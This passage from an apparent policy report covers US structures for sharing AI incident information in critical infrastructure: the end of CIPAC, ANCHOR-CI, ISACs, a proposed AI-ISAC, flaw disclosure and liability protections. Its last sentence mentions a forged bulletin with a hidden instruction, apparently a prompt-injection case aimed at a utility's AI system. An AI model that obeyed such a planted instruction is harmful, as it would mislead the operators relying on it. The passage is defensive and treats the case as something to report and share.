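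CISA's partnership with industry was also disrupted soon after the playbook came out. For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) had let companies and officials exchange information and agree on recommendations without being subject to the federal law on open advisory meetings, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. The administration ended CIPAC in March 2025, and operators soon saw their partnerships with federal agencies deteriorate, Smart Cities Dive reports.

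Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, dates from July 2026. CISA manages it and appoints members to four types of council, which cover infrastructure sectors, cross-sector threats, industry and regions. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that the new councils are also exempt from the open-meetings law. This should make companies more willing to discuss weaknesses, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the councils achieve anything. CyberScoop also reports that the framework will apply for at least two years. That gives CISA time to add AI incidents to the councils' work, if it has the staff.

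### Sector centres and a possible centre for AI

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects reports from organisations in one sector, removes identifying details where necessary and sends warnings to its members. Electricity, water, health care and finance all have one. Because members often buy the same products, an ISAC may be the quickest way to find out whether a strange forecast is a local problem. If three utilities report the same error on the night of an update, the update becomes the most likely cause.

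ISACs are organised by sector, which is a weakness for AI incidents because one provider may serve many sectors. A flaw in a document assistant could affect a hospital, a port and a power company on the same day, and each would report to a different centre. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 therefore called for a dedicated AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security, but it doesn't appear to have opened.

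In July 2026 the White House announced a group that brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could give operators direct contact with AI companies, but it might not help with other problems, such as a dosing model that has drifted.

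The White House also has an AI task force. In November it discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which recounts Reuters' reporting. In such attacks the intruder uses AI, and the operator's own model may not be involved. CISA isn't part of the task force, and experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

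A report published in August goes further and urges the government to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). It could also give utilities an obvious contact. But it would mainly protect models and data centres, and a waterworks would still need someone to tell it whether its chlorine model is safe to use.

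A small AI team inside the existing ISACs might be more useful than another separate centre. Operators already know whom to call there, and the team could compare reports across sectors. It would need agreements with the main AI providers, because only they can check whether a fault has appeared elsewhere.

### Reporting a flaw in the AI

An operator that finds a flaw before it causes an incident should normally tell the provider first, because the provider can warn its other customers and change the product. If the flaw affects several companies or the provider doesn't reply, the operator can ask a national response team or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the disclosure.

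The usual system for tracking software flaws gives each one a public identifier, called a CVE number. This works for a bug in the library that loads a model, but less well for a model that recommends too little chlorine in cold water, because there may be no faulty line of code and no single version in which the behaviour began. The operator should report such a flaw as a safety problem and include the readings that reproduce it.

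CoSAI also recommends submitting new attack methods to MITRE ATLAS so that other teams can write detection rules for them. MITRE runs a separate scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents. Both are better for learning than for urgent help, so neither belongs among the first contacts in an incident playbook.

### What deters operators from sharing

An organisation that shares a warning bears most of the burden, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose 30 utilities use the same faulty forecasting product and one spends two working days finding the cause. If it doesn't tell the other 29, they could spend a total of 58 working days repeating the work. But the first utility gains little from telling them, and its lawyers may worry about lawsuits, regulators, bad publicity and a dispute with the provider.

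American law reduces some of these risks, though each protection has limits.

| Protection | What it does | Limit for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protects companies from liability when they share signs of cyber threats, or defences against them, in the ways the law allows | Probably doesn't cover a report of drift, which involves no threat |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program | Can keep information that operators submit voluntarily from public disclosure | The operator has to request protection |
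| CIRCIA's own provisions | Limit public disclosure of required reports and their use in lawsuits and regulation | Depend on the pending rule for required reports |

The 2015 law is also close to expiry. A stopgap keeps its liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have pressed for renewal (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has been the obstacle in that chamber. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

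After a lapse, companies could still legally send warnings, but their lawyers would have to consider the risks each time, and an overnight incident leaves little time for that. Operators can prepare by agreeing with their lawyers now on a short report that staff may send without further approval. For the forged bulletin, the report would need only the hidden instruction and the document's hash for another utility to search its own library.
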